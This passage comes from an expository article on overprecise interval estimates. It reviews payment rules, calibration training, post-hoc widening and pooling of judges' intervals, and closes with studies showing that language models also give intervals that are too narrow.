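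Payment may also make no difference. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, asked 190 amateur bridge players in Warsaw how likely the declarer was to make the contract, a yes-or-no question. In two tournaments, three players drawn at random received a flat 100 złoty each (about 23 euros). In two others, the three players drawn received up to 200 złoty, depending on their accuracy. Over 2,318 forecasts, the players were poorly calibrated with either kind of payment. Contracts they thought practically certain succeeded about 75 percent of the time, and those they thought nearly impossible succeeded about 40 percent of the time. The stakes were small, though, and bridge players already have reasons to judge a contract well.

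### The most likely interval rule

The economists Schlag and van der Weele designed a simpler payment that allows for dislike of risk. It pays nothing for a miss and pays more for a hit the narrower the interval is. The researcher first sets a range that is sure to contain the answer, such as 0 to 100 for a percentage. If w is the interval's width as a share of that range, a hit earns

payment = (1 − w)^g, where g = (1 − γ)/γ.

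The researcher chooses γ, a minimum level of confidence between 0 and 1. At γ = ½, an interval that contains the truth earns 1 − w, where w is its width as a fraction of the range, so one covering a fifth of the range earns 80 percent of the maximum.

The payment depends on the interval's width but not its position. For any width, people do best to put the interval where they think it is most likely to contain the truth. If their belief has a single peak, the interval will hold the values they think most likely, whereas an equal-tailed interval can leave some of them out.

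The interval will also hold at least γ of the person's probability. Let P be the probability inside an interval of the best width. For someone who only cares about average earnings, a little more width must then gain as much through extra hits as it loses through lower payment. This happens when

(probability gained per unit of w) × (1 − w) = g × P.

If the distribution has a single peak, each further slice of the range holds no more probability than the last. The part of the range outside the interval, a fraction 1 − w, therefore holds at most g × P. It holds 1 − P, so 1 − P ≤ g × P, which gives P ≥ 1/(1 + g) = γ.

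The true figure may be much higher than this minimum. The table gives the best answers at γ = ½ for people whose beliefs about a date follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The cautious person considers a prize four times as large only twice as good.

| Attitude to risk | Permitted range | Best width | Probability inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 100 years | 30 years | 87 percent |
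| Cautious | 100 years | 37 years | 93 percent |
| Indifferent | 200 years | 39 years | 95 percent |

So the rule's minimum of 50 percent holds for cautious people too, but an interval given under the rule doesn't show how sure a particular person is. A group with a 60 percent hit rate would be above the minimum and could still be badly overprecise. The rule is a good way to find out which values people think most likely, but a poor test of calibration at 80 percent.

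In the first laboratory use of the rule, pairs of players each chose a number from 110 to 170 and gave an interval for the other player's choice. If the interval contained that choice, the player earned tokens equal to 15 percent of 60 minus the interval's width. The first intervals averaged about 18 points wide. In a second round, 34 players faced a new penalty for choosing low numbers, while 30 others played the same game again. The penalty made choices higher and a little more predictable, with a standard deviation of 17.5 compared with 19.4 in the unchanged game. Intervals moved up and became 26 percent narrower with the penalty, but their width stayed about the same in the unchanged game.

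People therefore adjusted the position and width of their intervals in the right direction. The average interval also contained the most common choices, but individual intervals can miss often even when their average is well placed.

In *Eliciting interval beliefs*, Peeters and Wolk (2017) paid participants using an interval scoring rule as they repeatedly forecast when a random series would end. Participants learned to place their intervals almost perfectly when the series was fairly stable. When it was volatile, they learned where to put the interval but not how wide to make it. *Predicting price intervals under exogenously induced stress*, which used the same kind of payment, tested whether participants understood the rule and measured their attitudes to risk, partly because people might widen intervals just to secure a payout.

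### Half an hour of paid practice

Dargnies and Hollard combined payment with practice. At the Sorbonne in Paris, 53 people answered 20 training questions, each with a range that was sure to contain the answer. They began with 20 euros. They lost one euro whenever their interval missed the answer, and when it contained the answer, they lost a fraction of a euro equal to the fraction of the range it covered. This is the most likely interval rule with γ = ½, except that the results were described as losses. After each question, participants saw everyone's intervals and earnings, ranked to encourage competition.

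They then gave 10, 50 and 90 percent intervals for ten new questions, as did an untrained control group of 34 people.

| Stated coverage | Hits out of ten, untrained | Hits out of ten, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 50 percent | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 90 percent | 4.8 | 5.3 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 10 percent intervals were already too wide, yet the trained group's median interval was wider than the control group's on seven of the ten questions and the same on the other three. If people had learned how much they knew, they would have narrowed these intervals, so the training seems to have taught them, at most, to make their intervals wider.

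Dargnies and Hollard emphasize that men's 90 percent intervals improved and women's did not. The evidence for the men's improvement is weak (p = 0.089) and comes from splitting a small sample by gender, so it is a poor basis for training men and women differently. The practice task may also have been unsuitable, because it never mentioned percentages and the person with the narrowest interval containing the true answer earned the most on each question.

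### The right answer, or your own hit rate?

Researchers distinguish outcome feedback, which gives the correct answers and perhaps a total score, from performance feedback, which compares a person's results with their stated confidence. For example, performance feedback might tell someone that 9 of their 20 intervals at 90 percent contained the truth, when about 18 should have. Someone whose interval for the length of the Nile misses can learn the correct length from outcome feedback, but one miss is a poor guide to how wide their next interval should be.

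Outcome feedback is more useful when the same quantity comes up repeatedly. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, told people the actual inflation rate after they had forecast it. In two experiments, people became less overconfident and overestimated inflation less. Both improvements lasted after the feedback stopped, so people had learned something rather than just trying harder while their answers were being checked. But part of what they learned was about inflation. More accurate forecasts can reduce overconfidence even if people are no better at judging their own ignorance, and that kind of improvement needn't carry over to rainfall or house prices.

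Performance feedback seems a better way to teach that skill. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) found that it reduced overconfidence. Early reports of training were enthusiastic, and *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes the gains as dramatic and quick. Later tests have been less encouraging, though they mostly concern yes-or-no or two-choice judgements, not intervals. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) tested a course of under 30 minutes on 153 business students, who forecast American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version reduced overconfidence modestly.

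Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two much larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the more populous of two cities and said how confident they were. One group learned whether each choice was right. Another also got a score that depended on their confidence and, after each block of questions, a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither group became better calibrated. Greenberg designed the points for intervals with this kind of practice in mind, so the result is discouraging for those points too, although the experiments didn't test them directly.

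### A course for intelligence analysts

The best recent evidence on training people to give intervals is Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024). They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. Each time, the analysts gave 90 percent intervals for the populations of 20 cities and answered 20 true-or-false questions, each comparing the populations of two cities.

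The course included six practice tests with both kinds of feedback. It also taught analysts to imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less sure than they said. For intervals, analysts applied this test to each bound separately, with the wheel set at 95 percent. They also practised assuming that an answer was wrong and explaining why, and the course taught them to start with extremely wide ranges.

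With training, the hit rate rose from a little under 40 percent to a little over 70, judging by the averages and test statistics that Kelly and Mandel report. Part of this gain may come from treating the bounds separately, a change of format that can raise hit rates without training.

The analysts' answers to the true-or-false questions suggest that they had mainly learned to be less confident. They were underconfident on these questions before the course and more underconfident after it. If they had become better at judging their own knowledge, they should have become more confident on these questions while widening their intervals. Improvement on the true-or-false questions was also unrelated to improvement on the intervals, even though both tasks were about city populations.

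The intervals themselves support the same conclusion. After the course, the analysts gave slightly narrower intervals for cities they knew better, but these intervals contained the truth slightly less often than those for unfamiliar cities. The effect was small (the correlation between familiarity and hits was only −0.14), but analysts who had learned how much they knew about each city should have had about the same hit rate for familiar and unfamiliar cities.

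A course that makes people less confident helps those who are overconfident, as almost everyone is when giving 90 percent intervals. But it would harm a calibrated analyst, and it might make someone it helps with intervals too hesitant about yes-or-no questions. The study had no untrained comparison group, but the two sets of cities were about equally familiar, so easier questions probably don't explain such a large gain. Half of the analysts took the second test within about a day of finishing the course, so the study can't show whether the gain lasts.

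### Learning from someone else's doubts

People might also learn calibration by seeing how sure another judge is in each case. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices and an image-recognition program. Participants judged how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show cancerous ones, again a yes-or-no question. They practised first with the correct answers, then with the program's answer shown after each of their own, and finally took a test without the correct answers or the program's.

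The program was right 94 percent of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from human judgements. Another group saw probabilities corrected to match the program's accuracy, so they were often close to 0 or 100 percent. The third group saw only the program's yes-or-no answers.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. According to a curve the researchers fitted to their answers, when these people said 90 percent, they were right about 65 percent of the time at the start and about 77 percent by the end. The corrected probabilities did not help, presumably because they nearly always expressed high confidence, so novices saw no examples of doubt.

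All three groups became slightly better at telling the two kinds of cell apart, and the group with the cautious probabilities did not clearly improve more than the others. This suggests that its members mostly moved all their answers toward 50 percent, which people can do without learning which cells are hard to classify. The equivalent for interval estimates is widening every interval.

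## Can intervals be corrected or combined after they are given?

If training mostly teaches people to widen their intervals, an analyst could skip the training and widen the intervals afterwards. In December 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a version of this that people can use on their own estimates. He started from a familiar problem. Someone who knows that people's ranges are too narrow may already have widened their own, and can't tell how much more to add.

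Gelman suggests first giving a reasonable range without thinking hard about the percentage, then widening it by arithmetic. Gelman assumes that such ranges contain the truth 33 percent of the time, as the average person's do. On a bell curve, the middle 33 percent extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the centre, and the middle 50 percent extends 0.67. The ratio is 1.56, so Gelman multiplies the range's width by 1.5 to get a 50 percent interval, then multiplies that by 3 to get a 95 percent interval.

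He tried this on the career passing yardage of Tom Brady, the American football quarterback. At 300 yards a game, 16 games a season and 20 seasons, Brady would have 96,000 yards. That seemed high, so Gelman took 100,000 as the upper bound and 20,000 as the lower. Since yardage is a positive quantity, he widened the range on the logarithmic scale. Its centre is √(20,000 × 100,000), or about 45,000, and each bound is a factor of 2.24 away. Raising that factor to the power 1.5 gives 3.34, so the 50 percent interval runs from 13,000 to 150,000. (On the ordinary scale, the same widening would have put the lower bound at zero.)

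The true figure is 89,214, which was already inside the first range, so the widening was unnecessary. That proves little, because a range with a 33 percent hit rate still contains the true figure one time in three. The 95 percent interval is more worrying. Tripling the width again on the logarithmic scale gives 1,200 to 1.7 million yards. The upper bound is 17 times the figure Gelman had first thought high, so widening the interval this way ignores what he knew about how many yards a quarterback can throw for.

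### How large should the factor be?

Gelman's calculation works for any stated coverage. The factor is the number of standard deviations that the stated coverage requires, divided by the number that the actual hit rate implies:

| Stated coverage | Actual hit rate | Factor if errors are bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 33 percent | 1.6 |
| 80 percent | 48 percent | 2.0 |
| 90 percent | 44 percent | 2.8 |
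| 95 percent | 43 percent | 3.5 |

The factor in the last row is far below the median factor of 17 that people in Yaniv and Foster's 95 percent group needed. In that group, 5.5 percent of the errors were more than ten times the interval's width, so even intervals twenty times as wide would have missed slightly more than 5 percent of the time. If the errors had followed a bell curve, an error that large would have been more than 11 standard deviations from the centre, which in practice never happens.

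Errors like these have heavy tails, which means very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows. Differences between questions are enough to produce heavy tails. The judge from the previous section has a hit rate of 44 percent with 20-year intervals because errors are four times as large for unfamiliar events as for familiar ones. If the errors followed a bell curve, widening the intervals by a factor of 2.2 would raise the hit rate to 80 percent. It actually raises it only to 70 percent, and reaching 80 percent takes a factor of 3.4. Reaching 95 percent takes a factor of 6.6, compared with 3.4 under a bell curve. Even these larger factors make the intervals too wide for the familiar events and too narrow for the unfamiliar ones.

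Scientists' error bars have the same problem. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared old physics measurements with later, much more precise ones. The electron mass recommended in 1961, for example, was 3.3 standard errors from the value accepted in 1990. If errors followed a bell curve, 5 percent of the old values would be off by more than two standard errors. The actual share was 15 to 30 percent, depending on the kind of measurement. About 5 percent were off by more than four standard errors, roughly 700 times the share expected on a bell curve.

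Shlyakhter's explanation is that the true spread is a multiple of the stated one, and that the multiple varies from case to case. A mixture of bell curves with different widths has tails that shrink far more slowly than a single curve's. Under this model, a 95 percent interval for physical measurements must extend about 3.8 stated standard errors each way instead of 1.96. His approximation gives about 8 for the United Nations' population projections and official American energy projections, assuming the forecasters meant their low and high values to enclose 68 percent of the probability.

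The energy projections give some support to correcting intervals by a factor. In 1983, 1985 and 1987, forecasters made projections for 1990. The 1987 projections had somewhat smaller errors but also narrower ranges, so the ratio of error to range was about the same in all three years. A factor estimated from one year's projections would have suited the other two.

### Using a person's own record

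*Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) estimates the correction from an expert's own past answers. The method multiplies the median and the distance to each bound by separate factors, so it can correct for guesses that are too high as well as intervals that are too narrow. One expert on space debris had given 90 percent intervals for the number of tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years, and 18 of the 26 true counts fell outside them. The central estimates of this expert's factors were 0.41 for the median, 2.1 for the distance to the lower bound and 7.7 for the distance to the upper bound. The expert's interval for the following year was 572 to 865, and the corrected interval was 2 to 1,490.

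The expert's opinion probably no longer adds anything to that interval. The 26 true counts ranged from 12 to 823, a range little more than half as wide as the corrected interval. If the next year's count is equally likely to take any rank among the 27, that range will contain it with probability 25/27, or 93 percent. This kind of correction is more useful when the record comes from other questions and the quantity itself has no history.

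Clemen and Lichtendahl also combine the records of seven experts to correct the intervals of a new expert who has no record. A 90 percent interval of 400 to 500 from such an expert becomes 38 to 1,202.

Any of these corrections can go wrong if the people giving the estimates know about it. Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage's warning that an analyst and an expert may be "on the escalator to perdition" if the expert suspects the analyst of adjusting the answers. Clemen and Lichtendahl have no strong counterargument, but they believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated.

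Suppose an expert's 80 percent intervals used to contain the truth 48 percent of the time, but the expert has since learned to make them twice as wide, so they are now calibrated. If an analyst still applies the old correction factor of 2, the intervals double again and contain the truth 99 percent of the time. Their expected interval score, in units of the expert's typical error, is then 5.2, worse than the 4.4 of the original, too-narrow intervals. Shlyakhter therefore recommends applying a factor only after someone has estimated the uncertainty in the standard way, and stating the factor openly so that others can undo it.

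Another option is to widen the range and return it to the person who gave it. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* describes two experiments with general-knowledge questions. Asking people to consider hypothetical bets or to argue against their own estimates was not very effective. Stretching their initial range by a multiplier, then asking for their probabilities again over the new range, worked better. Asking again lets the person rule out impossible values in the wider range, such as 1.7 million passing yards.

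### Three judges and one number

Pooling several people's answers is the other way to improve intervals without changing how anyone thinks. It has a long record with single-number guesses, where errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the median guess of an ox's weight by visitors to a livestock show was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds from the truth.

There are several ways to pool intervals. Suppose three judges give 80 percent intervals of 20 to 40, 30 to 50 and 60 to 80, and the true value is 48. Only the second judge's interval contains it.

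| Method | Pooled interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Average the lower bounds and average the upper bounds | 37 to 57 | 20 |
| Take the median of each | 30 to 50 | 20 |
| Take the outermost bounds | 20 to 80 | 60 |
| Average the judges' whole distributions | 25 to 74 | 49 |

For the last row, the analyst turns each interval into a bell curve, averages the three curves and reads off the 10 and 90 percent quantiles of the result.

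All four pooled intervals contain 48, but only one of the three judges' intervals does. The judges' interval scores are 100, 20 and 140, an average of 87, while the averaged bounds score 20. Averaged bounds can never score worse than the judges' average score, because the interval score penalises each bound in proportion to its distance from the truth, and high and low bounds offset each other when averaged.

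If the true value had been 90, all three judges' intervals would have been too low, so their errors would not have offset one another. The averaged bounds would have scored 353, the same as the judges' average score. Every other pooled interval in the table would also have missed.

The same thing limits how much a larger group can help. Averaging bounds leaves the typical width unchanged, so the hit rate rises only if the centre of the interval gets closer to the truth. The next table starts with judges whose 80 percent intervals contain the truth 48 percent of the time, and assumes bell-shaped errors and intervals of equal width. In the last column, half the variance of each judge's error is common to all the judges, perhaps because they read the same newspaper.

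| Number of judges | Hit rate, independent errors | Hit rate, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 percent | 48 percent |
| 4 | 80 percent | 58 percent |
| 16 | 99 percent | 62 percent |
| Unlimited | 100 percent | 64 percent |

Combining the intervals of four overprecise judges gives a calibrated interval if their errors are independent, and adding more judges makes it too wide. The combined interval stays too narrow, however many judges are added, if they share the same errors.

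### What disagreement adds

The averaged bounds in the example are 20 apart, and would still be 20 apart if the third judge had said 600 to 620. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, considers this the method's basic fault. Averaging whole distributions takes disagreement into account, because the variance of the pooled distribution is

average of the judges' variances + variance of the judges' means.

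In the example, this is 61 + 289 = 350, so most of the pooled uncertainty comes from the distance between the judges.

In theory, a pooled interval could be narrower than any single judge's. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* shows that for unbiased estimates with independent errors, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances. Here, the three judges would get equal weight, and the pooled interval would be about 41 to 52. But if the judges were calibrated and independent, their midpoints would be this far apart less than one time in a thousand. The disagreement is evidence that their intervals are too narrow or that some of the judges are biased.

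Cooke compared the methods on 49 expert panels, which together had 530 experts and 580 questions with known answers. He applied the Classical Model's calibration test, described earlier, to each panel's pooled quantiles. Averaged quantiles failed at the 5 percent level in 28 panels, and averaged distributions failed in 2. The accuracy of averaged quantiles was almost unrelated to panel size, with a correlation of −0.09. In one panel of six experts forecasting oil-related quantities, averaged distributions scored 0.88 for accuracy and averaged quantiles scored about two in ten billion.

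The comparison favors averaged distributions because the test barely penalizes intervals that are too wide. If a panel's 90 percent intervals contained all ten true values, with five on each side of the medians, the panel would pass comfortably with an accuracy of 0.55, however wide the intervals were. Averaged distributions probably err by being too wide. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) points out that they tend toward underconfidence as the judges' means spread out. In Cooke's panels they were also only about half as informative as averaged quantiles. Still, averaged quantiles did poorly, failing the test in 28 of 49 panels.

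### Experiments with larger groups

Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed three sets of intervals by drawing random groups of judges and pooling each group's answers. They added their own method, in which the pooled interval runs from the lower quartile of the lower bounds to the upper quartile of the upper bounds. This interval is wider when judges disagree, but the most extreme judges are ignored.

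The first set came from 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students of banking and finance, whose 90 percent intervals had hit rates of 33 percent on general knowledge and 22 percent on economics and finance. The second came from 25 of Soll and Klayman's participants. In the third, 63 business students predicted the prices of 40 unnamed stocks, and their 90 percent intervals had an unusually high hit rate of 82 percent. Park and Budescu also describe an experiment by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler with 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm, in groups of up to 20.

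| Judges | Stated coverage | Averages or medians of bounds | Quartiles | Outermost bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders and finance students | 90 percent | Far below 90 | Much higher than averages | Up to 100 |
| Soll and Klayman's participants | 80 percent | Never above 65 | 81.5 with 8 judges, 83 with 16 | Above 80 in large groups |
| Students predicting stock prices | 90 percent | Closest to 90 | Above 90 from 4 judges | 99.4 with 8 judges |
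| Brokerage analysts | 90 percent | Below 90 even with 20 judges | Not used | Near 100 with 20 judges |

Most of the quartile method's benefit came from combining the first four judges. Averaging distributions overcorrected on one of the two subjects the traders were asked about. With Soll and Klayman's participants, neither averaging distributions nor plain averaging produced intervals that contained the truth more than 65 percent of the time.

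The outermost bounds always reach a high hit rate eventually, because another judge can widen the interval but never narrow it. On two of the traders' questions that Park and Budescu examined for width, the outermost bounds became far wider as groups grew, while the intervals based on averages and quartiles stayed about the same width. Quartiles and medians had the best rescaled interval scores on those questions, and the scores of the outermost bounds quickly got worse. For the brokerage analysts, the midpoint of the outermost bounds also moved further from the truth as the group grew, because it depends entirely on the two most extreme people.

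Averages of bounds have a milder version of this weakness. The traders and students sometimes gave enormous numbers, and a single one can pull both averaged bounds upward. Medians did better on their general-knowledge questions, as did averages that left out the highest and lowest values of each bound. In *Collective wisdom*, Lyon, Wintle and Burgman (2015) also found that removing outliers and then averaging gave the most accurate best estimates, in a meta-analysis that Park and Budescu say covered 15 experiments. Methods that also took account of each judge's confidence and precision did no better, although Yaniv and Foster had suggested in 1997 that giving narrower intervals more weight might help. Lyon and colleagues measured how close the pooled estimate came to the truth, so their result doesn't show which method gives the right hit rate.

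The best method therefore depends on how overprecise the judges are. Quartiles suited very overprecise groups but overcorrected for the stock-price students, for whom medians were enough. *Combining Interval Forecasts*, the published version of the work by Gaba and colleagues, adds that the best method also depends on how correlated the judges' errors are. An analyst has to know both in advance, so pooling still requires a record of past answers.

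Without such a record, averaging distributions is a reasonable choice for a small panel of experts who disagree. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers running trials in rare diseases, says this may do better than averaging bounds, though it is harder to do. According to *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the average of the experts' distributions ranked in the better half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions between February and May 2020. Its average rank was higher than that of any expert who answered ten or more of the surveys.

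## Do language models' intervals have the same fault?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give intervals that are too narrow. This matters for the study of human judgement because some explanations of overprecision involve motives that a program presumably lacks. A manager may give a narrow sales range to look knowledgeable, and a student may just want to finish the quiz. Moore argues that overprecision in both people and artificial agents comes from overlooking ways of being wrong.

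Narrow intervals from a language model fit that theory but don't prove it. The models learn from text people wrote, so they may be copying a human habit, as they seem to copy others. For example, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5 percent about nine times out of ten, much as people do. But the paper also cites evidence that neural networks in general tend to be overconfident. A network that sorts photographs has no human estimates to copy, so imitation probably isn't the whole explanation.

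### Estimating in powers of ten

*LLMs are Overconfident* introduced FermiEval, a test of intervals at several levels of stated coverage. Fermi questions ask for a rough figure that few people have looked up, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. The answer is given as an exponent of ten, so 11 means about 10¹¹ pounds of ants. The researchers took their questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and used 500 for the test and another 500 to work out corrections.

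They tested GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic and a small Grok model from xAI. (The Grok model is Grok-3-mini in the text but Grok-4-fast in the results.) All three were cheap, and their makers have since released far more capable models. Three freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-32B, OpenHermes-2.5 and TinyLlama, were also overconfident.

The prompt described the model as a careful estimator and allowed brief reasoning. The reply had to end with two whole numbers, L and U, such that 10^L to 10^U was a 90, 95, 99 or 99.8 percent confidence interval. L and U could be equal if the model gave a single power of ten enough probability. The whole reply had to be under 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

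GPT-4o-mini's 90 percent intervals contained the answer 63 percent of the time, its 95 percent intervals 59 percent, and its 99 percent intervals 64 percent. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the hit rate hardly changed with the confidence level. Across the three main models, the 99 percent intervals contained the answer 65 percent of the time on average. Rounding to whole powers of ten can't explain the low hit rates, because it should only raise the hit rate of well-calibrated intervals.

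Many of the misses were large. The researchers applied the interval score to the exponents, so a miss by a 90 percent interval adds 20 points for every power of ten between the interval and the true value. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 27.9. If its intervals were about two powers of ten wide, its misses averaged about three and a half powers of ten, though a few absurd answers could account for much of that average.

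Some of the misses may be due to errors in the answer key. For the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, the key gives 13, as a power of ten. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.85 square centimetres, so the correct number is about 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that confidently answered 14 would have been marked wrong. The other examples in the paper look about right, but errors like this one would lower the hit rate at every confidence level.

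### The same correction for every question

The researchers corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses past misses to decide how much to widen new intervals. For each calibration question, the analyst records how many powers of ten the answer lies beyond the nearest bound, using a negative number if the answer is inside the interval. With 500 questions and a target of 90 percent, the correction is the 451st smallest of these numbers. If it is 3, the analyst extends every new interval by three powers of ten at each end, so 10⁴ to 10⁶ becomes 10¹ to 10⁹.

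The method guarantees a hit rate of at least 90 percent on average, whatever the distribution of the errors, provided the new questions are like the old ones. In FermiEval, the corrected intervals had hit rates close to the stated ones at every confidence level. The table gives the average interval score of the three main models, where lower is better.

| Stated coverage | Score before correction | Score after correction | Reduction |
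|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25 percent |
| 95 percent | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28 percent |
| 99 percent | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59 percent |

But a corrected model is like the judge who has only learned to give wider intervals. The correction widens the model's intervals for the weight of the world's ants and the force on a tennis ball by the same number of powers of ten, even if the model can estimate one much more accurately than the other.

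### Does the stated percentage matter?

To explain why the hit rate levels off, the FermiEval researchers propose a "perception tunnel". In this theory, the model has a reasonable distribution for the answer, but each time it replies it uses only a slice of that distribution, in a random position. The slice holds a fixed share of the probability, β, and the model reports the slice's quantiles as if they were those of the whole distribution. An interval with stated coverage C then really holds

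β × C

of the probability. If β is 0.65, the hit rates at 90, 95 and 99 percent should be 59, 62 and 64 percent, close to GPT-4o-mini's results. The theory resembles naive sampling, under which someone who relied on five remembered examples would have a ceiling of 67 percent.

Levels of 90 percent and above are a weak test of the tunnel theory, because β × C barely changes over that range. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, where they asked GPT-4o-mini for intervals at five levels from 60 to 95 percent. On questions from a broad set of exams, its hit rate was 67 percent at the 95 percent level and 69 percent at the 60 percent level. The theory predicts a fall to about 42 percent at the lower level, or to about 61 percent if half of the model's intervals were certain to contain the answer. So the percentage requested seems to have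 had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's intervals, which the theory doesn't allow for.

People do much the same, so both people and models can look well calibrated at one level by chance. When Bahaj and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step on the exam questions, its 80 percent intervals contained the right answer 81 percent of the time, and its 95 percent intervals did so 80 percent of the time. A researcher who tested only the 80 percent level would have called the model well calibrated.

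Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the stated percentage and the width of the interval. This is weak evidence, and less convincing than the flat hit rates, because some answers were in the trillions and others were single digits, so differences between questions would hide any widening.

Newer models do respond to the percentage. *QuantSightBench* asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80, 90 and 95 percent intervals. All three gave wider intervals at higher levels, but not wide enough, and the shortfall grew with the percentage. GPT-5.4's hit rate was 75 percent when it was asked for 90 percent intervals and 68 percent when the prompt didn't specify a percentage.

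### Hit rates at the same stated coverage

The table lists the results for people from earlier sections beside results for models. The questions differ from row to row, so the table can't show whether people or models are better calibrated.

| Stated coverage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 39 to 66 percent, depending on format; 36 percent for managers | 77 percent (GPT-4o, stock returns) |
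| 90 percent | Usually 30 to 60 percent | 63 percent (GPT-4o-mini, Fermi questions); 62 to 79 percent (11 models, news) |
| 95 percent | 43 percent (students, general knowledge) | 59 percent (GPT-4o-mini, Fermi questions); 9 to 44 percent (11 models, population statistics) |
| 98 or 99 percent | 54 to 79 percent at 98 percent (Harvard students) | 65 percent at 99 percent (three models, Fermi questions) |

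The news results come from *QuantSightBench*, which has 1,000 questions about figures reported between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest hit rate, at 79 percent, and DeepSeek v3.2 the lowest, at 62 percent. Most models had hit rates above 80 percent when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65 percent when it was over 100,000.

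Some of these questions required little forecasting. One asked how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in an Air India crash that happened that June. Another asked how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, which they had settled in November 2024. A model could find such answers by searching, so the hit rates may be higher than they would be for real forecasts.

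The much lower figures at 95 percent come from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models for statistics such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with "a 95% confidence interval". In textbooks, a survey's confidence interval reflects only sampling error. If 20 percent of 10,000 respondents qualify, that interval is less than 2 points wide. Models that took the phrase this way would give very narrow ranges without being overprecise, so the wording may explain part of the shortfall.

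Hobor and colleagues also used conformal prediction, but multiplied the widths instead of adding to them. By their formula, the corrected interval extends 2 to 5 times the original width on each side of the estimate, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide as the original, not 2 to 5 times as they report. That is still less widening than Yaniv and Foster's typical student needed at the same stated coverage.

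Larger models did better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth 43 percent of the time, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 10 percent. Human experts, by contrast, did little better than novices in McKenzie and colleagues' study. More reasoning before the answer didn't raise hit rates overall in Hobor and colleagues' tests. In *QuantSightBench*, it raised Opus 4.5's hit rate from 65 to 73 percent but didn't raise GPT-5.1's.

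The nearest comparison for 80 percent intervals comes from Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*. They adapted their questions from the survey of managers whose hit rate appears in the table. They gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock, then asked for a low figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that the next month's return would be below it, and a high figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be above it. Over almost 10,000 forecasts, 76.9 percent of returns fell between the two figures.

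Chen and colleagues conclude that language models gauge risk better than people do, but the tasks were very different. The managers were forecasting the whole stock market and weren't given a list of past returns. Taking the 10 and 90 percent quantiles from the list given to GPT-4o would have produced a hit rate of 79.0 percent, slightly better than the model's own. Using the list sensibly is still an achievement, since the people in Brown's experiment were badly overprecise even with historical data in front of them.

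### Does the format matter?

People's hit rates usually rise when they give each bound separately, but nobody seems to have compared the range and two-point formats on a language model. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared two other formats on GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model. The model either chose a type of distribution and its parameters, such as a mean and standard deviation, or gave five quantiles. The choice of format made no important difference, but both formats require a whole distribution, so the result doesn't show whether a model would also do better if it gave each bound separately.

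Their results also show that models are overconfident on some topics but not others. On questions about company finance, even the best models' intervals had to extend about three standard deviations on each side of the estimate to capture 80 percent of the true values, whereas 1.28 is enough for a well-calibrated bell curve. On questions about jobs and salaries, the models' distributions tended to be too wide.

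FermiEval includes something like a binned format. Before a model writes a number, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the researchers read off these probabilities for the different powers of ten. Intervals built from them raised GPT-4o-mini's hit rate from 63 to 85 percent at the 90 percent level, and from 64 to 90 percent at the 99 percent level. But at the 90 percent level, the interval score got worse, rising from 27.9 to 33.3. The researchers took the probabilities from inside the program, so this isn't quite a change of question.

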